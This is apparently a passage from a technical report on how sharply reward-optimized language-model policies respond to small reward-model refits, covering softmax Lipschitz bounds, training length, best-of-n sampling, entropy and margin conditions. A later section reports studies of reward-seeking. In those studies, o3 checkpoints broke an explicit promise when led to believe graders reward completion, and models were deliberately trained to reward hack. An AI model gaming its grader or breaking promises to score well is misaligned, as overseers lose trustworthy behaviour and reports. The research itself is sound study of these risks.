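*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that λ/2 is the smallest possible constant for every p-norm, including the Euclidean norm. In one of Nair's examples with λ = 1, two of ten options tie and the other eight score 20 less. A tiny change to the rewards in the most sensitive direction moves the probabilities by 0.49999995 times the length of that change. Nair also corrects a paper that gave the constant as ¼. Dong points out that ¼ is correct for a different quantity, the slope when one score varies and the other stays at zero, as with θ above.

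For language models, the total variation version is usually more useful. If a refit changes the scores of a million responses by 0.01 each, the largest change is 0.01, but the Euclidean length of the change is 10. At λ = 10, using the largest change gives a bound of 0.05, while using the Euclidean length gives a bound of 50, which is too large to rule anything out.

### Changes that are small only on average

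These constants assume that no reward changes by more than h. Developers seldom know whether a refit meets that condition. They can measure how much scores change on a sample of responses, but the average change can be small even when the score of a rare response changes a lot.

Suppose the reference policy gives one response with probability 1 in 10,000, all responses score 0, and a refit raises this response's score to 1. The root-mean-square change in score under the reference policy is only 0.01. But at τ = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the response's weight by exp(10), about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.01% to 69%.

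Using this measure, Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the difference in true reward between two optimal policies, each trained on a different reward model. The bound is a constant times the root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores, times the standard deviation of the true reward, both taken under the reference policy. In the worst case the constant can be as large as exp(2R/τ)/τ, where R is the largest absolute score that either model gives. For R = 1 and τ = 0.1 this is nearly 5 billion. So sensitivity grows in proportion to λ when h is the largest change, but when only an average change is known, the guarantee weakens exponentially in λ, because the average over the reference policy's responses can be small even if the change is large on the responses that strong optimization will favour.

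### What happens at a tie

Where an argmax policy jumps, a softmax policy switches by degrees, and for two options the size of the shift has an exact formula.

Suppose that answer B scores d more than answer A, and a refit raises A's score by d and lowers B's by d. The gap in A's favour goes from −d to +d. A's probability was 1/(1 + exp(λd)) and becomes 1/(1 + exp(−λd)). The difference is

(exp(λd) − 1)/(exp(λd) + 1) = tanh(λd/2).

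The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), nearly equals x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. The table, calculated for this report, uses d = 0.01.

| λ | Probability of A before | Probability of A after | Shift, tanh(λd/2) | Lipschitz bound, λd/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.75% | 50.25% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0.462 | 0.5 |
| 1000 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 0.9999 | 5 |

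Each tenfold increase in λ raises the shift about tenfold until the shift approaches its maximum. At λ = 1000, almost all the probability has moved, and the Lipschitz bound of 5 is useless because no probability can change by more than 1.

Raising λ beyond 1000 would make almost no difference to this refit, but it would make the policy sensitive to even smaller changes in reward. A's probability goes from 25% to 75% when λd = log 3, about 1.1. This takes a d of 0.11 at λ = 10, 0.011 at λ = 100 and 0.0011 at λ = 1000. As λ grows without limit, the required d shrinks to zero, which gives the jump of the argmax policy. The same change in reward moves much less probability when the options are far from a tie.

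Adding more options doesn't increase the largest possible shift. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) proves that the total variation between two distributions is at most tanh of a quarter of their Hilbert distance. The Hilbert distance between two policies depends on the ratio of each option's new probability to its old one, and equals the logarithm of the largest ratio divided by the smallest. For softmax policies, each ratio is exp(λ × change in reward) times a common factor. If no reward changes by more than d, the Hilbert distance is therefore at most 2λd, and total variation is at most tanh(λd/2). The reference policy cancels out of the ratios, so for the exact RLHF optimum the worst case is tanh(d/(2τ)), whatever the reference policy and however many responses are possible.

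### Many steps, or one

Xu also bounds the sensitivity of a policy that makes a series of choices and earns an entropy bonus at every step. The highest Q-value in the Bellman equation gives way to a smoothed version, (1/λ) log Σ exp(λQ). If no Q-value changes by more than D, the smoothed value doesn't either. As in the previous section, a change of at most h in each step's reward therefore changes the Q-values by at most h/(1 − γ). In each state the policy is a softmax of the Q-values, so its total variation distance is at most

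λh/(2(1 − γ)),

or h divided by 2 × temperature × (1 − γ). At λ = 10 the constant is 50 for γ = 0.9 and 500 for γ = 0.99. In the second case a reward change of only 0.002 per step already brings the bound to 1, where it excludes nothing.

With no discounting, γ is 1, so the denominator is 0 and the bound sets no limit. Xu's theorem excludes this case, in which a small change in reward at every step of an endless task can add up to any amount. But standard RLHF matches this case. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows that the KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences for its tokens, all weighted equally, so a token-by-token version of the usual objective has no discount.

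Treating the whole response as one action avoids this difficulty, because changes can't accumulate over later steps. If no complete response's score changes by more than h, the policy's distribution over responses moves by at most λh/2, or h/(2τ), regardless of how many tokens the responses contain.

The same bound applies to the distribution of every token. Given any partial response, the optimal policy still gives each possible completion a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/τ). This is again a softmax policy, so the distribution over completions moves by at most h/(2τ). The next token is part of the completion, so its distribution can't move more than that.

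Xu's bound grows because Xu assumes the reward can change at every step. If a reward model scores only the finished response, the reward can change only once per response. If developers score each of T tokens separately, and each score can change by h, the total can change by Th and the bound becomes λTh/2. With 1,000 tokens, this equals Xu's bound at γ = 0.999.

### λ depends on the scale of the reward

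λ and the rewards appear in the softmax formula only as the product λr, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ or halving τ. If developers double all the rewards and double τ, the policy stays the same. Its Lipschitz constant per unit of reward halves, but every change in reward is now twice as large in those units. We therefore can't tell how sharply a policy with a λ of 100 chooses unless we also know how far apart the rewards are.

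The usual way of fitting reward models suggests a natural unit for reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Aminian, Asadi and colleagues use in their analysis, raters prefer one response to another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward. A softmax policy with λ = 1 follows the same formula when it chooses between two responses that the reference policy makes equally likely. If the reward model fits the raters perfectly, this policy therefore chooses each response as often as the raters do. In general, the policy's log-odds are λ times the raters'. When 55% of raters prefer the flattering answer, the policy gives it 55% of the time at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 10 and almost always at λ = 100.

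Scores from real reward models may not stay in this unit. A penalty on large parameters shrinks the scores, and refitting the model on more clear-cut comparisons can enlarge them. If refitting multiplies every score by 1.5, the ranking of responses stays the same, but a policy trained on the new scores behaves as if λ had increased by 50%.

The same KL coefficient can therefore produce very different sensitivity to reward in two training runs. Xu's experiments used a coefficient of 0.001, which corresponds to λ = 1000 at the exact optimum. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and differ in score by 0.001, the optimal policy picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. If they differ by 0.01, it does so 99.995% of the time.

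## Are more capable optimizers lower-temperature responders?

The formulas so far treat λ as a setting with no link to ability, so a developer could train a brilliant model at λ = 1 or a poor one at λ = 1000. But λ might still measure how good an optimizer is, because raising it never lowers the expected reward that a softmax policy earns from a fixed set of options. If so, refitting loops should become harder to settle as the systems inside them improve. The best argument for this reading doesn't assume a softmax policy.

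### Low regret forces a steep response

Suppose a responder chooses between options A and B, and its regret never exceeds δ, whatever the two rewards are.

1. Give A the reward G/2 and B the reward −G/2. Every choice of B loses G, so the responder can pick B with probability at most δ/G.
2. Swap the rewards. Now it can pick A with probability at most δ/G.
3. The probability of A has therefore fallen by at least 1 − 2δ/G, while each reward has changed by G.
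4. The ratio of the two, (1 − 2δ/G)/G, is largest at G = 4δ, where it equals 1/(8δ).

The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 1/(8δ), and halving the worst-case regret doubles this lower bound. Both results, and the two comparisons that follow, were derived for this report.

A two-option softmax policy is only about 11% steeper than it has to be. When one option leads by g, the policy loses g/(1 + exp(λg)) on average, which peaks at about 0.28/λ. Setting δ to that peak gives a floor of about 0.45λ, while the policy's actual constant is 0.5λ. A rule that raises A's probability linearly from 0 to 1 as A's lead goes from −8δ to 8δ meets the floor exactly.

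For a given limit on regret, the minimum sensitivity to reward rises with the number of options. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) studies this trade-off between regret and sensitivity for every rule that turns a list of rewards into choice probabilities. The proof starts with n tied options, where a rule that treats them alike picks each with probability 1/n. If one option's reward then rises by 2δ, failing to pick it gives a regret of 2δ, so a rule with regret of at most δ must pick it at least half the time, however large n is. The KL divergence between the new and old choices is at least ½ log n − 1, so the Lipschitz constant, measured in KL divergence per unit of reward, is above (log n − 2)/(4δ). A softmax policy with λ = (log n)/δ keeps its regret within δ and has a constant below 2λ, so other rules can improve on it only by a constant factor.

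Epasto and colleagues prove that the floor for total variation distance also grows in proportion to (log n)/δ if the change in the reward function is measured by the largest change in any single reward. The constant λ/2 from the previous section doesn't depend on the number of options when λ is fixed, but λ has to rise with the number of options to keep regret fixed. If the change in reward is measured by Euclidean length instead, they find a piecewise linear rule whose constant is smaller than softmax's by a factor of about log n, though still of order 1/δ. This rule never picks an option that scores more than δ below the best.

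Some people would call an optimizer good if it always gets, say, 90% of the best available reward, whatever the scale. That standard is much harder to reconcile with smoothness. If two options score 0.001 and 0, the responder must pick the better one at least 90% of the time. If the scores are swapped, it must pick the other option at least 90% of the time, so at least 80% of the probability moves when each score changes by only 0.001. Shrinking the scores further makes the ratio of probability moved to score change arbitrarily large. Epasto and colleagues prove in general that no rule with such a guarantee has a finite Lipschitz constant.

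The argument from regret has two limits. First, it doesn't show that a bad optimizer responds smoothly. An exact optimizer that wrongly adds 0.2 to the score of every flattering answer has avoidable regret, but its behaviour still jumps, at θ = −0.2 instead of at 0. Second, the argument requires low regret under both assignments of reward, so it doesn't apply to a system that does very well under the rewards used in training but would do badly if they were reversed. Whether the argument applies to a stronger optimizer in practice therefore depends on what makes it stronger.

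### Training for longer

One way to optimize harder is to train for more steps. For a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every option, the natural policy gradient method multiplies each option's probability by exp(η × reward) at every step, where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that this is the classical multiplicative weights algorithm, also called exponentiated gradient. If the rewards stay fixed, t steps multiply each probability by exp(ηt × reward) before rescaling. The result is a softmax policy with λ = ηt and the starting policy as its reference.

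With η = 0.1, a flattery bonus of θ = 0.1 and even starting odds, the policy flatters 73% of the time after 100 steps and 99.995% of the time after 1,000.

Each step is itself a small KL-penalized problem. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes it as maximizing η × expected reward minus the KL divergence from the current policy. The penalty in RLHF pulls towards a fixed reference, but this one is measured from wherever the policy has got to. It therefore limits the speed of training and not how far training goes. For any finite η the step depends smoothly on the values of the actions, and it approaches the greedy choice as η grows without limit, as *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes. (In a task with many steps, the values change as the policy improves, so λ = ηt is exact only if a whole response counts as one choice.)

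Developers usually train language models with plainer policy gradient methods, which behave differently. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse these methods for simple softmax policies. An output's logit is its log-probability up to a constant shared by all outputs, and its advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average. In the simplest case, each logit grows at a rate equal to the output's advantage times its current probability. Because of this extra factor of probability, the logits of very unlikely outputs barely change.

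For two answers, the equations have an exact solution (worked here). Starting from even odds, the log-odds z of flattery after training time t satisfy

z + sinh z = θt,

where natural policy gradient would give z = θt. At θt = 10, natural policy gradient has reached 99.995% flattery and the plain method 94%. The gap is wider if flattery starts at 1%: natural policy gradient needs θt = 4.6 to reach even odds, and the plain method needs about 54. But the probability of flattery, as a function of θ, has a steepest slope of t/8 under the plain method and t/4 under the natural one. Training twice as long doubles the sensitivity in both cases.

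The dependence on current probability makes a real training run much less sensitive to some changes than the exact optimum is. In the previous section, a response with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 rose to 69% at λ = 10 when its score went from 0 to 1. With the plain method, a single alternative answer and a training time of 10, it stays at about 0.01%. Shang and colleagues prove more generally that if two reward functions differ only on outputs that are rare enough at the start, the policies trained on them stay close in total variation distance. The required rarity depends heavily on training time. If the reward error is at most 1 and the policies must stay within 0.01 of each other, those outputs must start below about one in a million for a training time of 1, in the units of the simplest case. Each further unit of time divides that threshold by 22,000. This is only a sufficient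 condition, and the two-answer example shows that it can be much stricter than necessary.

They also prove that plain policy gradient can stall for an arbitrarily long time around an output with mediocre reward if the policy was more likely to give that output than the best one. The stalled policy may be almost deterministic, as if produced by a very high λ, but its regret is large and further steps barely reduce it.

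Training speed also depends on how well the reward model separates the answers the policy tends to give. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the scores under the initial policy. Cutting v by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. If the policy gives two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, and their scores differ by θ, the variance is p(1 − p)θ², which is zero when the scores are equal. A training run of limited length therefore does little to shift probability between two answers with nearly equal scores, so the resulting behaviour changes gradually as θ changes.

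Some training methods can remove that protection. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt. In the form given in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only honest and flattering answers, and nothing else affects the scores. Then the size of θ cancels and only its sign remains (worked here). A bonus of 0.001 pushes the policy as hard as a bonus of 1, and the outcome of training jumps at θ = 0 however short the run is. In practice, scores also vary with wording, length and other features, which keeps the standard deviation from shrinking with θ and makes the response gradual again.

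### Judging rewards more accurately

An optimizer can also improve by making smaller errors in estimating each option's value. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, smaller errors mean a higher λ, as the previous section explained. Other error distributions give much the same result. For example, if the responder misjudges each of two scores by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, the probability of flattery changes by about 0.28/σ per unit of score difference near the tie. Averaging four independent estimates of each score halves σ and so doubles this slope (worked here).

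Game theorists use λ in this sense. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better responses more often but don't always choose the best one. In *Learning Game Representations from Data Using Rationality Constraints*, Gao and Pfeffer (2012) write that λ can be interpreted as a player's degree of rationality. At λ = 0 the player picks every strategy equally often, and as λ grows without limit, play converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone responds optimally to everyone else. They used the model to infer a game's payoffs from limited observations of play, and treated it as a soft assumption that enough data could override. Because λ summarizes how people play, citing the label "degree of rationality" as evidence that cleverer players have a higher λ would be circular.

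The errors also have to be drawn afresh for each choice. If a training run has a fixed error in how it values flattery, its behaviour still jumps, but at a different θ. Errors that vary between prompts smooth the overall rate of flattery, because the behaviour switches at different values of θ on different prompts. With a more accurate optimizer, those values would be closer together.

### Searching through more samples

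Shapira and colleagues used best-of-n sampling in their sycophancy experiment. This method returns the highest-scoring of n answers without further training the policy. A larger n means a stronger search.

Suppose each sample is flattering with probability p, all flattering answers score θ, and all honest ones score 0. If θ is slightly positive, the system returns a flattering answer unless all n samples are honest, which gives a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If θ is slightly negative, it does so only when all n are flattering, with probability pⁿ. The jump at the tie is the difference,

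1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ.

| Samples, n | Jump if p = 0.5 | Jump if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.99997 | 0.15 |
| 64 | almost 1 | 0.47 |
| 256 | almost 1 | 0.92 |

Best-of-2 is a weak optimizer that responds abruptly to small changes in reward. Its Lipschitz constant is already infinite, and a larger n makes the jump bigger but not steeper. Best-of-2 also has substantial regret, because at p = 0.5 it returns the worse answer a quarter of the time, however much worse that answer is.

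The jump depends on all answers of a kind having the same score. If scores also vary from sample to sample, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s, best-of-n responds smoothly. For large n, it behaves approximately like a softmax policy with the original sampling policy as its reference. Its λ is about 2.7/s at n = 100 and 4/s at n = 10,000 (calculated here from the standard approximation for the largest of many normal draws). Taking a hundred times as many samples raises λ by only about half because the gaps between the top scores shrink slowly as n grows.

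### What falling entropy tells us

If training acts as a falling temperature, the randomness of the policy ought to fall too, and in many experiments it does. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. They set the KL coefficient to 0. Policy entropy, averaged over tokens, dropped sharply at the start and went on falling to near zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Performance R tracked entropy H closely along the curve

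R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the data. On this curve the policy gives up randomness for accuracy, and accuracy can rise no further than b − a, its value when H reaches 0.

Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance between how likely an output already is and how much its logit rises. Under a softmax policy, entropy falls when the logits of already likely outputs rise most, and increases when a rare output's logit rises. The covariance they measured matched the changes in entropy and stayed mostly positive throughout training.

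Entropy is nevertheless a poor measure of λ. If a softmax policy starts from even odds, its entropy falls steadily as λ rises. But if the policy starts out flattering 1% of the time and the reward favours flattery, raising λ first increases its entropy, from 0.06 to 0.69, the point at which flattery is as likely as honesty. Entropy falls only as λ rises further.

Low entropy can go with low sensitivity. At λ = 100, a two-option softmax policy that picks one answer 99.9% of the time has a slope λp(1 − p) of only 0.1, compared with 2.5 at λ = 10 when the two answers are tied. A policy whose entropy has collapsed may hardly react to a small refit, because for most prompts one answer is far ahead. A high λ makes the policy react sharply on the prompts where answers are still tied, but average entropy doesn't show how many of those there are.

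Entropy doesn't always decline during training either. Cui and colleagues say their pattern may not be universal, since other groups saw different ones with other models or with data from other policies. In *VIMPO* (2026), entropy fell almost monotonically under two versions of GRPO, but under a new algorithm it made a slight recovery late in training. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents to do household tasks in a text game or shop on a simulated website. Entropy fell while the agents learned the required format for their actions, then surged, subsided and surged again, so more training didn't steadily lower anything like a temperature in these agents. Li and colleagues attribute the surges to the way the network represents correct and incorrect attempts similarly, so that suppressing the incorrect ones also suppresses correct ones. Reward often stagnated or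 fell during a surge.

Much of the variation comes from developers' choices. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on entropy, which are the threshold at which training clips large updates, the number of updates made on each batch of older samples, and the diversity of the training data. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) argues that entropy collapses by default once positive advantages dominate training, but that a suitable choice of updates can keep it up while reward still improves. Cui and colleagues did something similar by holding back updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance. This kept entropy higher and made their models better at mathematics, so in this case the more capable model had the more random policy.

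### Ability possessed and optimization applied

At the exact optimum, λ = 1/τ, where τ is the KL coefficient that developers choose, so λ does not depend on how capable the model is. At that optimum, a model that could win a mathematics olympiad responds to its reward model with λ = 1 if it was trained with τ = 1, while a small model trained with τ = 0.001 has λ = 1000.

For reasoning tasks, however, practice has moved towards weaker penalties. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves out the KL term and cites several other groups who found its effect on these tasks negligible or counterproductive. Without a penalty, training has no finite λ to settle at, so the effective value depends on when the developers stop. Omitting the penalty is easier to defend when a program checks the answers than when a learned reward model scores them, because more optimization will find more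 of a learned model's mistakes. Whether developers of more capable models also choose a lower τ when they train against learned reward models depends on their habits and can't be determined mathematically.

Ability does matter in a way that λ leaves out, because it changes which options a model has. Suppose a reward model overrates a certain kind of subtle, well-argued false answer. If a model is too weak to write such an answer, refitting can double or halve the answer's score without affecting the model's behaviour. Once a model can write it, its behaviour responds to the score at the same λ. In the regret argument, the weaker model has unlimited regret on some reward functions because it can't produce the option they favour. A larger set of options may also make near-ties among the best few more common.

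New options can also raise a model's reward without lowering its regret. If a weak model's answers score between 0 and 1 and a stronger model's between 0 and 3, the stronger model may earn far more at the same λ yet fall short of its own best answer by as much as the weak model does, or more. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't by itself show that δ has fallen, and the floor of 1/(8δ) changes only when δ does.

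So the same model can respond gently to one reward model and sharply to another. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for training speed, showing that a reward model can separate one policy's likely answers well and leave another policy with an almost flat objective. The λ that matters for a refitting loop therefore depends on the policy, reward model, training method and stopping point together. A more capable system makes a high λ possible, or easier to reach, but somebody still has to apply that much optimization.

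### Does a trained policy pursue reward at all?

A more basic objection is that a trained policy may not maximize reward at all. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues this for policy gradient methods. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. If an agent gets reward for putting trash away, training reinforces recognizing trash and picking it up. It reinforces thoughts about reward only if the agent was already having them. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and doubts that training usually produces one.

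Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce policies that seek it, pointing to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward in training. Theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy assume that the agent tries everything, which a real agent won't do.

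Other researchers pressed the point in the comments:

- Paul Christiano expected a policy of choosing whatever will be rewarded to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, and so expected gradient descent to favour it over time. He thought that incomplete exploration could prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.
- Steve Byrnes replied that an agent might come to want task completion from its first few examples, and by the time the two came apart it could be clever enough to steer clear of experiences that would change its aims.
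- Lukas Finnveden found that plausible if reward and task differ only in extreme cases, such as seizing control of the reward. He found it much less plausible where small differences are everywhere. His example was human feedback, where a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like.
- A co-author of the earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* agreed with the account of reinforcement but thought that paper already contained it.

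Finnveden's case is the relevant one for a refitting loop, since learned reward models differ a little from the intended task nearly everywhere.

Turner's objection weakens the link between optimization and sensitivity less than it might seem. In a refitting loop, the responder is the training run, and the trained policy is its output. Changing the reward can change which habits are reinforced, so the policy can differ even if it consists entirely of habits that don't represent reward. For example, natural policy gradient produces a softmax policy with λ = ηt without any option representing reward. But the objection does undermine the regret argument, which requires near-optimal behaviour under every assignment of reward. If exploration is incomplete and habits persist, a run may do well on the rewards it encounters but be far from optimal after a change in the reward for an option it never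 tried.

A policy that does pursue reward would also be sensitive in another way, because it could change its behaviour as soon as its beliefs about the grader changed, before any retraining. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

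| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing graders reward completion | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This is very close to the swapped rewards in the regret argument. If the grader's preferred behaviour is worth G, the average loss over the two conditions falls from 0.42G at the earlier checkpoint to 0.11G at the late one. Random choice would lose 0.5G. If the figures are treated as softmax choices with the same stakes, λ rose between five- and sixfold (both calculations are this report's own). The trend was similar for harmless coding-style choices. Behaviour changed comparatively little for pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described.

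Deliberately training models to reward hack, meaning to cheat on tests to score well, had a similar effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account, reports that this training raised the shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b. The shift grew far less in a second model, Kimi K2.5.

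In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner keeps the original position but considers reward-seeking more likely than before, partly because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. Turner distinguishes exploiting a badly specified task, which models do often, from pursuing the reward signal itself. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model step by step towards tampering with its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the essay thought models like o3 do want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise describes current misbehaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly centred on performing well in training and evaluation.

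The o3 figures come closest here to direct evidence that more optimization makes behaviour track reward more sharply. They compare checkpoints of one model, so they concern the amount of training rather than general ability. The documents also completely reversed the grader's preferences, and a policy can respond strongly to a reversal without being sensitive to the small changes that a refit usually makes.

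## How often does a small reward change cause a large change in behaviour?

A Lipschitz constant describes the most sensitive case, which for a softmax policy is a tie. The policy responds far less when one option is clearly ahead. A small refit may therefore change a policy with a λ of 1000 almost completely or hardly at all, depending on how many of its decisions are close.

### Decisions with a clear winner

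Suppose one of two options leads the other by a reward gap g, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. A softmax policy picks the leader with probability

s = 1/(1 + exp(−λg)),

and the slope of this probability with respect to the gap is λs(1 − s). The table, calculated here, compares a gap of 0.1 with a tie.

| λ | Probability of picking the leader (g = 0.1) | Slope at g = 0.1 | Slope at a tie |
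|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 1.97 | 2.5 |
| 15.4 | 82.3% | 2.24 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.33 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 25 |

Raising λ magnifies every change in the gap, but it also pushes s towards 1, where there is little probability left to move. With x = λg, the slope equals xs(1 − s)/g, which is largest when x(2s − 1) = 1, or x ≈ 1.54. The slope therefore peaks at λ ≈ 1.54/g, where it is about 0.22/g and the policy picks the leader 82% of the time. At much higher λ, the slope is close to λ exp(−λg), so it falls almost exponentially.

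If a refit narrows the gap from 0.1 to 0.08, the leading option's probability falls by 0.5 percentage points at λ = 1, 4.1 at λ = 10 and only 0.03 at λ = 100. As long as the same option stays ahead, the strongest of these optimizers changes the least. If the refit instead reverses the gap, from 0.1 to −0.1, that option's probability falls by 5 points at λ = 1 and 99.99 at λ = 100.

Having many alternatives weakens this protection. If a million options each score 0.1 less than the leader, a softmax policy with λ = 100 picks the leader only 2% of the time, because the others together outweigh it. At λ = 200 it picks the leader 99.8% of the time. In general, λ times the gap g has to exceed the logarithm of the number of close rivals before the policy concentrates on one option. This matters for language because, according to Xu, nearly equal values are common in reasoning and creative writing.

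### Averaging over many decisions

One reward model scores answers to many prompts, and the gap differs from prompt to prompt. Count flattery's lead over honesty as positive when flattery scores higher and negative when honesty does, and let f be the density of this lead across prompts. If θ is a bonus that raises the lead equally on every prompt, the overall rate of flattery rises with θ at the mean slope

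∫ λ s(λg)(1 − s(λg)) f(g) dg.

The factor that multiplies f is a bell-shaped curve with a height of λ/4 at g = 0, a width proportional to 1/λ, and an area of 1 for every λ. As λ grows, the curve narrows around zero, so the mean slope tends to f(0) if f is bounded and continuous.

For example, if the lead is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, f(0) is about 0.80 (calculated for this report).

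| λ | Slope of a tied decision | Mean slope over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.80 |
| 1000 | 250 | 0.80 |

Even an argmax policy has a mean slope of 0.80. Its answer to each prompt jumps, but different prompts jump at different values of θ. Raising θ by 0.01 completely changes the answers to about 0.8% of the prompts and doesn't affect the rest.

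An exact optimizer can therefore have a finite sensitivity ε. If the two kinds of answer count as one unit apart and f never exceeds a fixed maximum, whatever the value of θ, then ε is at most that maximum and the convergence theorem may apply. A refit may also change different scores by different amounts. If no score changes by more than h, a lead changes by at most 2h, so an argmax policy can switch only on prompts where the old lead was within 2h of zero. The share of such prompts is about 4hf(0), or 3% for h = 0.01 in this example.

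Averaging also limits the earlier argument that low regret requires a steep response. That argument used the worst regret over all possible rewards, which is about 0.28/λ for a two-option softmax policy. Average regret over a varied population falls much faster as λ increases, roughly as 1.6f(0)/λ². At λ = 100, the worst-case regret is 0.0028 and the average in this example is 0.00013. So average regret can approach zero while the mean slope stays near f(0).

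Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this faster fall in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*. To estimate how well a population would do if everyone received their best treatment, they replace the maximum with a softmax average, which is easier to analyse. If the density of the gaps is bounded near zero, the error from this replacement shrinks as 1/λ² instead of 1/λ.

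### When the density near zero is not bounded

Theorists often describe how common small gaps are with a margin condition, under which the share of decisions with a gap between 0 and u is at most a constant times uᵃ. A larger exponent a means fewer close decisions. Whitehouse and colleagues apply the condition to the density of gaps, which is then at most a constant times uᵃ⁻¹ near zero. If the density is proportional to uᵃ⁻¹ there, the mean slope at high λ is proportional to λ¹⁻ᵃ (derived here). For a = 1, the mean slope levels off, as in the table. For a = 2, there are hardly any close decisions, and the mean slope falls as 1/λ. For a = ½, the density is infinite at zero, and the mean slope grows as the square root of λ.

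Exact ties are worse, because if a share m of the prompts is tied, those prompts add mλ/4 to the mean slope, which grows without limit as λ increases. Whitehouse and colleagues can allow any number of exact ties because the value of the best policy is the same whichever of two equally good treatments a patient gets, but that choice can make a large difference to behaviour.

Exact ties in reward are normal when a program marks each answer right or wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that any way of dividing probability among the correct answers then earns the maximum reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small experiment, with a KL penalty and λ = 50, on models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Across eight random base models, an average of 99.6% of the trained policies' outputs were valid, but the policies had collapsed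 onto a few of the valid outputs, with a mean total variation distance of 0.70 from the target distribution. The reward did not favour those outputs over the other valid ones, so a slight extra reward might well have changed which outputs the policies collapsed onto.

Most work on margin conditions studies how much reward a policy loses by acting on slightly wrong values, with reassuring results. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that when the gap is small, a wrong choice is more likely but loses less reward. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) turns this into a bound. If every value is within e of the truth, the choice can be wrong only where the gap is at most 2e, and a wrong choice there loses at most 2e. When a = 1, the share of such decisions is proportional to e, so the expected loss per step is proportional to e². *Fast Rates for the Regret of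 Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also finds that regret shrinks faster than the error in the values, even where gaps are positive but arbitrarily close to zero.

A policy's choices can be much less stable than its value estimates. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) points out that even uniformly accurate values can lead to unstable action selection when many states have weak margins, meaning that the best action is only slightly better than the next best. A refitting loop is exposed to this instability because raters judge the answers the policy gives.

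The density near zero also has to stay bounded from one refit to the next. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) distinguishes a margin condition on the final, optimal values from one that holds at every iteration. The first implies the second only if the estimates are close to the optimal values, and only for gaps that are not too small compared with the remaining error. In the flattery example, f(0) may be low at the current θ and high at the next, and refitting can itself push the policy towards ties.

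### One exploit on many prompts

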